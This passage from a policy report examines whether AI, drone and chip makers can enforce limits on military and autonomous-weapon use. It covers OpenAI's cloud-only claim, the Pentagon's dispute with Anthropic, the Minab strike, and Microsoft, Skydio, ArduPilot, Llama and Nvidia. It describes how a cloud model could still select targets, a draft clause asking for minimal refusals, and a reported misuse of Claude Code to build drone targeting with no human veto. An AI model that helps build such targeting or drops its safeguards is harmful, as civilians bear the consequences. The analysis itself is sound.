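OpenAI says one of these layers, its cloud deployment, "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". Edge deployment here means running the model on the weapon itself.

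The claim is right about one important group of weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a model in a data centre, and enemies jam radio links for this reason. Delay is a problem even when the link holds. If a remote model takes three seconds to answer, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour has moved 50 metres. The last part of an attack on a moving vehicle needs software on board, and the large models that OpenAI sells are badly suited to it.

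Keeping a model in the cloud does not prevent its use in an autonomous weapon, because a target can be chosen well before the last seconds of an attack. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets is autonomous wherever the computing happens. Suppose a drone circles over a valley and sends back a picture every ten seconds. A model in a data centre picks out a parked missile launcher and returns its position, and much simpler software on the drone flies it there. A delay of several seconds makes no difference because the launcher is not moving. The model has chosen the target without a person and without leaving the cloud. OpenAI could say that the onboard software, and not its model, powers the weapon. That would be a poor defence, since the restriction is meant to keep machines from choosing targets and the model chose this one.

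The communications link a model would need to send messages to a weapon often exists already. If the operator of a drone such as Anduril's Altius decides during the flight whether to attack or abort, the drone must be able to receive messages, and a model could use the same link.

Other weapons need no link, because all target selection happens before launch. A cruise missile, for example, can fly to coordinates loaded beforehand without a model on board. US Central Command uses Palantir's Maven system for this stage, and Maven also ranks the targets and helps match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

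Maven remains decision support in practice only if a person reviews each target carefully. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so each target may have been reviewed for much longer than that, but the public does not know how long. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, warned that such processes could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp". Attacks would then be autonomous in practice, and cloud-only deployment would not have prevented this.

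A remote model could also help to build an autonomous weapon without being part of it. For example, an engineer in any office could use the model to write the code that a drone uses to recognise tanks.

According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only term did not matter because military use of this kind would take place in the cloud anyway. Anthropic had reason to play down OpenAI's safeguards, since it was a competitor and had just lost the Department's business, but the engineering supports its view on this point.

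A better barrier would control what the model is connected to, because a model can act only through the programs it is allowed to use. If those programs include a weapon's control system, the model's location hardly matters. If the model can reach the weapon only through a screen where an officer has to confirm each target, it cannot launch anything by itself, wherever it runs. The integrator normally builds that connection, so a supplier would need the integrator's promise to include the confirmation step and keep it. OpenAI's public statement mentions no barrier of this kind.

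### The refusal-rate papers

OpenAI's contract might contain such a barrier in a part that the public cannot read. In September 2026, The Intercept reported on papers from its lawsuit, including OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers on Google and xAI have no such section. That may mean little, because OpenAI's section is in its agreement on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's agreements on those networks.

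The papers also raised doubts about OpenAI's trained refusals. One version of the contract, P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables, and defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording when the Department proposed it in a draft, and that the Department removed it before the two sides signed.

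The evidence on whether the clause took effect is mixed:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft.
- A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003.
- A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the paper with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow.
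- A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that it might be a draft but was unsure what the document was or why the Department had released it.
- A Pentagon spokesman later said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

The spokesman's statement would be true even if the clause had applied for three weeks in February, until the next amendment replaced it. OpenAI's denial is broader and covers every contract it has signed. A false denial would also be a serious risk for OpenAI, because the Department has promised to release the correct version. The draft explanation is therefore more likely than not, but outsiders cannot confirm it yet. The government also blacked out the text of a section with the same heading, about mission models, in the amendment of 27 February.

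The paper is a draft, but it records the Department's wish for fewer refusals. How worrying that is depends on what "minimal" means, and the paper gives no figure. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is possible, since a planning staff can't work with a model that declines every question about air strikes, and Anthropic also loosened its model for government customers. In theory, a supplier could agree to few refusals of permitted work and still refuse forbidden work.

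Permitted and forbidden requests are hard to separate in practice because they can use the same words. A model that almost never refuses will answer both. If the Department obtained such a model from any supplier, the restriction would have to depend on other safeguards or on the contract. OpenAI has publicly rejected what the draft apparently requested, saying that it will not supply "guardrails off" models and that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national-security work.

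### Asking the integrator after the Venezuela raid

If technical monitoring doesn't show how a customer is using the system, the supplier can ask. Sometimes a customer asks first whether a use is allowed, though the supplier learns nothing this way about customers who do not ask. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that in an earlier dispute, contractors working with federal law enforcement wanted Anthropic to make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that the company declined.

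Two sources told Axios that the American military used Claude during the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). The military had obtained the model through Palantir. How the military used it remains unclear, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarises.

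Accounts of what Anthropic did next disagree. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the model had been deployed. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official says one executive asked another whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Amodei told Hegseth that Anthropic had raised no concerns and had not discussed the raid with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations. These accounts could all be true if one side asked an ordinary question and the other heard it as a complaint.

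The Department treated the question as a warning. In his memorandum of 2 March, which justified the supply-chain-risk designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their existing terms clearly permitted. The district court was unconvinced and found nothing in the record to show whether the question concerned Claude's ability, the morality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. The appeals court gave the episode more weight. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes a passage of the court's opinion that mentions "alarm" within the Department and its main contractor, and doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

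The military had some reason to be uneasy. Planners told Semafor they feared relying on a company like Palantir and then finding mid-operation that a supplier's rule barred them from using the tool. A question about a secret raid could look like the first step towards that. A government also has good reason not to tell a software company who did what during a raid. But if a supplier cannot see how its product is used and the customer punishes it for asking, it can only take the customer's word that its restriction is respected.

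As far as anyone has reported, neither of Anthropic's two exceptions covered the raid, so a full answer to its question would probably have revealed no breach. That makes the reaction more discouraging for other suppliers, because Anthropic suffered a great deal for asking.

A contract that provided for a report every three months on the types of task the model had performed could reduce the tension. Nobody would need to call Palantir after a raid, and asking a question would no longer signal distrust. The Department said in March that it would convene a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expects to take part, and the group could agree on a common form for these reports. This is compatible with Hegseth's position, since he objected to companies contesting individual uses, and the reports would only describe types of task after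 the fact.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February, the first day of the American campaign in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated and concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei called the strike terrible and said of Claude's part in it that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

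The Next Web considers the two statements difficult to reconcile, since someone who does not know how the military used a model cannot know that a person made the decision. Amodei may know how Maven works in general, and if the system requires an officer to approve every target, then a person approved this one, whatever Claude did. This is only a partial answer, because he would be relying on what Palantir or the Department has told him about the system, and he had no independent way to check that officers followed the procedure on a day with 1,000 strikes.

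Claude may also have had nothing to do with the school being targeted. Maven uses several AI tools, and human analysts can also propose targets. An investigator would need to know which program proposed the school, what data it used, and what the approving officer saw. Central Command may have those records, but Anthropic does not.

Complete access to Claude's requests and answers would not show whether the strike stayed within the restriction, because the ban on lethal autonomous warfare depends on what a person did after the model answered. The evidence for that is in the command post. The most useful records would show when the system proposed the target, when an officer approved it, and what else the officer opened in between. An approval four seconds after the proposal would suggest that the officer had not checked the proposal. A supplier that wants its restriction to require more than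 a formal approval should ask for these times in the contract, because its own product will not supply them.

A supplier could follow all its own rules and still have contributed to the children's deaths, since Anthropic, for example, permits target analysis. A supplier that looks only for breaches would therefore have no reason to investigate Minab.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense are the clearest public case of a supplier stopping a forbidden military use. The use was surveillance rather than weapons, and outsiders discovered it.

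The company had first done its own review after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza. It examined documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It added that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, so the review could not cover those.

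On 6 August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, because it said the report contained more precise allegations. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

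The reviewers never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, emails and messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from obtaining. The earlier review of the same customer had found nothing, and the August reviewers seem to have succeeded because they knew what to look for.

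Because Microsoft ran the servers, it could end particular services without having to ask the customer to stop, while continuing others, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. It also had no part in the Nimbus contract, which reportedly banned suspending service. Anthropic had no such control on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The cut-off had limited effects on the surveillance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* refers to public reporting that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a joint letter in which several human rights groups asked the company to do more.

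The case also shows that a company cannot always rely on local staff for information. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. The subsidiary's chief left in May 2026, and several managers from its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft does not discuss the departures in its own summary, but it promises to review how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face a similar conflict between their employer and the command they work for.

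Microsoft has since added an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse, and it is strengthening the reviews it conducts before signing national-security contracts. The channel seems more promising than the reviews for finding breaches, since the evidence in this case reached the company through people who told a newspaper what they knew.

In the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, beyond its normal contract, and approved some requests while denying others. This counts against the Pentagon's view that a supplier cannot sensibly judge a military's requests one by one. But the arrangement was short and outside the usual service, so it is a weak model for a weapon system in daily use.

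### What a supplier can see along the supply path

The table follows a model from the developer to the unit that uses it. It shows what a supplier can normally see without special reporting terms, and who could provide the missing information.

| Link | What the supplier can see | What it cannot see | Who could tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own commercial service | Requests that its filters detect | The purpose, if the request does not reveal it | The customer |
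| Cloud company that hosts the customer's work | Amount and location of storage; which services the customer uses | Stored content, if the company promises privacy; the customer's own servers; other companies' clouds | Employees and journalists' sources |
| Integrator | The terms it agreed with the integrator, and answers to its questions | Which data reaches the model and what happens to the answers | The integrator's engineers |
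| Programme office | Test feedback and requests for changes | Contracts to which the supplier is not a party | The contracting officer |
| Classified network | For Anthropic, nothing after delivery; for OpenAI, whatever its filters and cleared engineers may report | For Anthropic, requests, answers and risk scores | Cleared inspectors |
| Weapon or other device that runs its own copy | Nothing, unless the device reports back | Every use | The weapon maker |
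| Military unit | Public reports | Who approved a target, how quickly and on what evidence | Military investigators |

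## Limits set by makers of drones, robots and open models

A weapon maker knows much more than a model developer about what its product does in use, and it could build in limits that a developer can only ask for. But the best-known American makers of autonomous weapons let their government set the limits. Robot companies and volunteer programmers have set stricter rules, but they usually lose control of the product when they hand it over.

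### Weapon makers that defer to the government

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, sees company restrictions that go beyond the law as a threat to democracy. He says people who want defence companies to set such limits want a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

In *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, a New York Times interview (Douthat, 2026), Anduril's president, Christian Brose, said the company could not sell the Pentagon weapons and then forbid it to fire them in Yemen or give them to Israel. He thinks a company that cannot accept this should decline defence work altogether, and he considers declining an ethical choice.

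Douthat asked what Anduril's own principles allow a machine to do without a person. Brose answered by citing existing US laws, policies and doctrine, and pointed out that Pentagon policy does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons. He expects the military to be much more cautious about a machine that hunts for targets than about one that defends a base against missiles. Anduril has not promised to refuse a sale if this prediction proves wrong. Brose also relies on the natural caution of military bureaucracies, but Hegseth's January memo set out to reduce that caution, with a monthly board for waiving requirements.

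Anduril's software includes a form of human approval. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), an article on the law of war, describes how Anduril's Lattice platform works on the Fury, a robotic fighter aircraft. The operator gives a general order, and Lattice divides it into tasks for a group of aircraft and proposes actions, but does not authorise lethal force by itself. Hivemind, a rival system from the American company Shield AI, works in a similar way.

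The article does not discuss whether the Air Force could turn off the approval step. But in a February 2026 test, a Fury switched between Hivemind and Lattice in flight and completed the same mission points under both. The government wants common standards that let it swap suppliers in this way. The Air Force could therefore remove a limit that exists only in one company's software by loading another company's.

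Shield AI's public statements on lethal force are hard to reconcile. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder and former Navy SEAL, calls the use of lethal force "100% a human decision" in Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*. Shield AI (2023) bases its policy on Directive 3000.09 and says human judgment includes options to limit an attack by time and area. Like the Directive itself, that wording could allow an attack in which the software picks every target.

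Shield AI also sells the tools for building such software. Tseng says two engineers can use them to make an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone in less than two weeks, a job that would have taken 150 engineers 18 months four years earlier. Some customers want these tools to depend less on their suppliers. When Shield AI (2026) announced an agreement with Singapore's defence technology agency, the agency's chief executive said the agency wanted to develop and field autonomy independently. Shield AI (2026) says it is also working with Taiwan on AI pilots for drones that must operate while an enemy jams their communications. Nobody can approve a strike during jamming, so any human decision has to come earlier, and the customer's engineers will largely determine when.

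Helsing, a German company that makes AI software and strike drones, uses similarly flexible wording. When it introduced its HX-2 drone in December 2024, it said the drone could search for and engage targets without a data connection, while an operator stayed "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person in the loop approves the attack, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. The phrase permits both, so it does not require a person to approve each attack.

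The weapon makers' position is at least consistent, and it avoids the problem of suppliers vetoing operations. But it adds no safeguard if the government's own rules are weak. Company leaders stated these positions in interviews or web posts, and could revise them just as easily.

### Skydio's change of position

Skydio, an American drone maker, published principles in 2020, when it still sold drones to consumers. They include the promise "We will not put weapons on our drones" and a commitment to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. Both were still on its website in November 2026, although its chief executive had disowned the promise on a podcast five months earlier.

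Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said that the company had got "some things wrong" and that it was not Skydio's place to tell soldiers what they could do. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that he confirmed the Army had experimented with grenade droppers on Skydio drones, and that calls inside the company to stop this had failed. In 2025, soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio X10D using a 3D-printed device.

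DroneXL considers the experiments exactly what Skydio had promised not to do. Read literally, the promise covers only weapons that Skydio itself attaches, and soldiers armed the drone. But Bry acknowledged that people inside and outside the company had understood it as a promise to stop the military from arming its drones. A company that wants to restrict its customers has to say so, preferably in the sales contract, because a promise about what "we" will do does not bind them.

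Bry also argued that restrictions cause "adverse selection", because responsible buyers obey a supplier's terms and go without the capability, while terrorists ignore the terms and use it. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* quotes him as saying that terrorists "don't care what our policy says". This is a good objection to a restriction meant only to keep a capability away from bad actors. It is weaker against a restriction based on unreliability, because an unreliable weapon endangers bystanders and friendly troops even when a responsible army uses it.

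Skydio also had a commercial reason to change its mind. In March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 X10Ds for over $52 million, according to DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time*. Bry did not directly withdraw the commitment to oppose fully autonomous weapons, and a person controlled the grenade releases. But EFF, a digital-rights group, takes his remarks to mean that Skydio will not place any restrictions on how customers use its drones.

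### The robot makers' letter

In October 2022 six robot companies, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree, signed an open letter about armed robots. They promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support others who did. They feared that armed robots would harm people and damage public trust in machines they hoped to sell to workplaces and homes.

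The letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, printed in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), is narrower than its title. The companies that signed it would review customers' plans only "when possible", and said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. A signatory could therefore object to a private individual who fixes a rifle to a robot dog without objecting to an army that buys a purpose-built armed robot. The letter set no penalty for breaking the promise and named nobody to judge a breach, though the companies admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

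Armed robots kept appearing. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) noted in an update that by December 2022 a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped into place by a drone. The update does not name the company, so it is not evidence that a signatory broke its pledge.

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a joint exercise with Cambodia, and press reports identified it as a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. That could well be true, since its robots are cheap and widely available, and an army can buy one through a dealer. If so, Unitree kept its promise not to arm robots, but its promise to review customers' plans did not stop the army from arming one.

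### Boston Dynamics' sale terms

Boston Dynamics has gone furthest in turning its promise into enforceable terms. The December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) forbids buyers to use Spot, its four-legged robot, as a weapon, to enable any weapon, or to harm or intimidate a person or animal. If a buyer does so, the warranty is void, the software licence ends automatically, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions.

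The terms normally cap what either side can recover, but the cap does not apply to a buyer who breaks the weapons ban. That buyer must also cover claims from people the robot injures. American police departments must adopt and publish a use policy that addresses weapons, among other subjects, before the company delivers a robot.

These remedies are stronger than the ones the company described when sales began. In 2020 Michael Perry, a vice president, told the Associated Press (in an interview carried by NDTV) that the company could cancel a buyer's warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot. Letting a licence expire is slow, but it should stop the robot even if the owner keeps it offline.

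The best-known test of these limits came in 2021, when the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let internet users steer it around a gallery. According to MSCHF, Boston Dynamics offered it two more robots for free if it removed the gun. The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog* reports that MSCHF refused and warned its audience that every Spot had a "backdoor override". Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project and pointed out that breaching its terms would void the warranty on a $74,500 robot. Vice concluded from this response that the company had no control over a Spot after selling it.

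The robot malfunctioned during the event, but The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* gives no cause, so the malfunction is not evidence that the company switched it off. Boston Dynamics has since added a right to disable the robot to its terms, which weakens Vice's conclusion for later sales. The company knew about the breach only because the artists advertised it. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* presents the company's sale terms as proof of its long-standing opposition to armed robots, but those terms do not help the company discover a customer who works in secret.

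### ArduPilot, which anyone can copy

ArduPilot is free autopilot software for drones, boats and other vehicles, written by volunteers and companies around the world. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, one developer recalls that the project's developers voted some years ago to keep it out of weapons. The code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) bars members of the development team from knowingly supporting the arming of vehicles that run the software. It also bars them from designing, testing or using such weapons, even when they are not representing the project. Maintainers can reject a contribution that breaks the code and ban the contributor.

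These rules apply to ArduPilot's developers but not its users. The software is released under the GPLv3, a standard free-software licence that allows anyone to run, change and share it for any purpose, including weapons. The licence also prevents the project from adding further restrictions. Even if every contributor agreed to change the licence, copies already distributed would keep the old one.

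In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones running ArduPilot to attack air bases deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spider's Web. Jason Short, one of the software's developers, wrote that he would "not in a million years" have predicted this, according to IndraStra's *ArduPilot* (2025). Chris Anderson, a founder, remarked that he had launched the project from his basement 18 years earlier. Neither had any way to stop the attack, and the code of conduct did not apply to the Ukrainian security service.

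Some people in the open-source community would not have wanted to stop Ukraine's drone attack on Russian aircraft. In OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025), Amanda Brock, who runs that industry group, defends the operation, arguing that Russia would have used the destroyed aircraft to kill Ukrainians. This is a problem for a ban that treats every armed drone alike, because the project refuses to help a country defending itself just as it refuses to help the invader, and both already have the code.

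Under the rule, the developers do withhold their help, which may be useful to an army without good engineers. When someone asked in the thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?* how the software coped with electronic warfare in Ukraine, a member of the project replied that the project would not discuss military matters. Another participant had already explained that the software is about as resistant to interference as the components around it, and that shielding helps. Such advice is useful to farmers as well as soldiers, so the project could hardly withhold all of it.

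ArduPilot has since extended the ban to AI coding assistants that contribute to the project, instructing them never to generate code that supports weaponisation, though an engineer with a private copy of the code can delete the instruction.

Makers of drone parts have one more way to limit military use, because they can refuse to sell to a buyer. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* bans sales of its flight controllers and other parts for weapons, targeting systems or military drones of any kind, and all sales to Russia, Iran and several other places. The company can turn away a buyer who admits to a military purpose, but once a dealer has resold a part, Holybro has no more control over its use than ArduPilot has over the use of its software.

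### Meta's Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's Llama language models are open-weight, meaning Meta publishes the trained parameters and others can run and alter copies. Unlike ArduPilot's licence, Meta's terms restrict how the models can be used. In 2024 its acceptable use policy prohibited uses connected with the military, warfare and espionage.

That November, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The paper described ChatBIT, a tool they had made by further training an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy.

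Meta could do little more, because the researchers did not need its servers and it could not take back the model's parameters. Meta might have sued for breach of the licence, but a Chinese court would have been very unlikely to order a military academy to delete a model, and a California court could not have enforced such an order. ChatBIT was apparently modest, with a training set of about 100,000 military dialogues, so the case is better evidence about enforcement than about military danger.

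Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, with Anduril and Palantir among its partners. It presented the decision as support for American security. The decision relaxed the ban for customers who would probably have obeyed it, while the Chinese researchers had ignored it. Bry's adverse-selection argument fits this case better than it fits Skydio's, because Meta's ban restricted only people willing to obey it.

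### Starlink as the contrast

Customers of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, own their ground terminals, but the terminals work only through SpaceX's satellites and with the company's permission. Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink for communications soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and began to use it to control drones.

In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it. SpaceX could do this without action by a court or contracting officer. In 2022 Elon Musk, the chief executive, had declined a Ukrainian request for coverage near Crimea to support an attack on the Russian fleet.

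These decisions show why the Pentagon objects to suppliers that can intervene. A private company used its own judgment in a way that affected what a country at war could do, and Ukraine had no equivalent service to turn to. The decisions also show that such a restriction can be enforced, unlike any promise in the robot makers' letter.

Even so, SpaceX's control was imprecise. Ukraine continued to use Starlink on some drones, partly because a terminal on a drone boat or bomber drone looks much like one in a trench. Russian forces also obtained terminals, despite SpaceX's refusal to sell to Russia. In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began to block unregistered terminals in Ukraine, which cut off many Russian users. Unlike a general ban on weapons use, the registration list allowed SpaceX to tell which terminals to block.

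A supplier that runs its AI as a service still does not control everything customers make with it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a freelance Russian team had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to build software for swarms of attack drones that picks targets, including people, with no human veto, according to DroneXL (2026). Anthropic could discover this because it runs the tool as a service, whereas it lacks that visibility on classified networks. But it cannot control the finished software, which belongs to the team just as a copy of ArduPilot would.

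### Nvidia chips in Russian drones

Chip makers have even less control. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on an August investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer and that the company had no say in its use.

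Operators had sent the drone towards a gas station. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, selected the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. None of the roughly six drones in the group emitted radio signals, so no one had a link through which to intervene.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The weapon might still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because the operators had already selected the gas station.

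Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the recovered drones were its Jetson Orin modules. It said it designs them for students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it cannot track them after sale. Many resellers sell them second-hand. Ukrainian investigators have found the module in four kinds of Russian weapon, including the V2U drone and an upgraded Shahed. American export controls cover Nvidia's large data-centre processors, but not these modules, which start at $249.

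An export rule would make the modules harder to get, though Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) treats the case as an example of how hard it is to keep technology from an adversary that can buy it through resale markets. Nvidia could also make the modules stop working unless they regularly checked in with its servers. That would inconvenience the many legitimate customers who run robots without an internet connection, and a capable military might well get around the check.

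General-purpose drone parts are useful to both sides in a war. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies sell compact modules, each a chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera, that add target recognition and navigation to many kinds of drone. A soldier could fit one without the drone maker's knowledge, and a rule that Skydio or Holybro wrote for its own software would not apply to it.

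### What the maker still controls after delivery

In all these cases, a maker's power to enforce its restriction depends on what the customer still needs from it after delivery. SpaceX could limit the use of Starlink to control drones because every terminal needs its satellites. Boston Dynamics has some power through its licences and repairs. Users already had everything they needed from Meta, Nvidia and the ArduPilot developers, whose rules prevented none of the uses described above. OpenAI's cloud-only deployment gives it the same kind of power as SpaceX, as long as OpenAI, not the customer, controls the servers.

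Drone users can depend on a supplier for something as simple as a battery. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio and cut off its only battery supplier, and Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for months. The sanctions limited what customers could do with the drones they already had, although they did not disable any of them. A maker would have similar leverage if it supplied the batteries itself, or the software updates its drones needed to resist new jamming.

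Withholding repairs, warranties or licence renewals works best on equipment that a customer means to keep. It is almost useless for one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their first mission. A maker that wants to keep its product out of such weapons has to check buyers and resellers before the sale, or build the product so that it needs permission to start.

A maker's control over its products also has no effect unless the maker is willing to use it. Skydio knew about the grenade tests and chose not to object, as its chief executive was entitled to do under rules the company alone had written. Skydio's customer was the largest buyer in its market, while Boston Dynamics' best-known dispute was with a group of artists. This contrast suggests that makers may be less willing to enforce their limits against important customers.

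The American military may refuse to buy from makers that keep the control they need to enforce their restrictions. If a combat unit came to rely on a Boston Dynamics robot, the company's right to switch it off would be hard to reconcile with the White House's June memorandum against supplier control.

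## When the customer rejects or breaks a restriction

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its two limits, and when the company refused, it shut Anthropic's products out of defence work. Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon broke either limit. The dispute is the main test so far of what a supplier can do when a military customer rejects a restriction, and of what the customer can do in return.

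### The supplier's choices

A supplier can protest, decline new work, cut off the service, terminate the contract or sue. Protesting loses the supplier no sales if the customer tolerates it, but the Pentagon did not tolerate Anthropic's protest. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum justifying the designation, as one reason the company had become a greater risk.

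A supplier that declines new work loses the sale but, in the past, has often lost little else, as Google found after Project Maven. However, the customer keeps using the product until the existing contract runs out.

Cutting off the service is the only response that stops a forbidden use at once, but only a supplier that runs the servers, as Microsoft did in Israel, can do it. Even then, the supplier has good reason to hesitate, since a cutoff during an operation could endanger soldiers and civilians who had nothing to do with the violation. It would probably also breach an ordinary procurement contract.

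Termination is more orderly, but the contract has to give the supplier that right. Termination also ends the supplier's income from the contract and its contact with the product's users, and it may leave the customer with a working copy.

A supplier that sues over a broken term can usually hope for damages, long after the breach. If the government has punished the supplier, a lawsuit can win a court order, but this is slow too. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026, winning one after 171 days and losing the other after 200. The second case took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had first allowed for removing Claude from its systems.

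Anthropic protested, declined the new terms and sued, but it did not terminate its agreement.

### The February ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. For that deployment it demanded an "all lawful uses" term that would also have covered its contractors and subcontractors. During the talks, Amodei offered several times to help the Department move off Claude.

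Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about its models being unsafe or compromised. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

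Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed the Department and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

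A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that the company would keep serving the Department for up to six months. This handover was much like the one Amodei had offered, but Hegseth added penalties that affected companies and agencies with no part in the dispute. Neither post mentioned whether the two limits would still apply during the handover.

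### Two designations and a war

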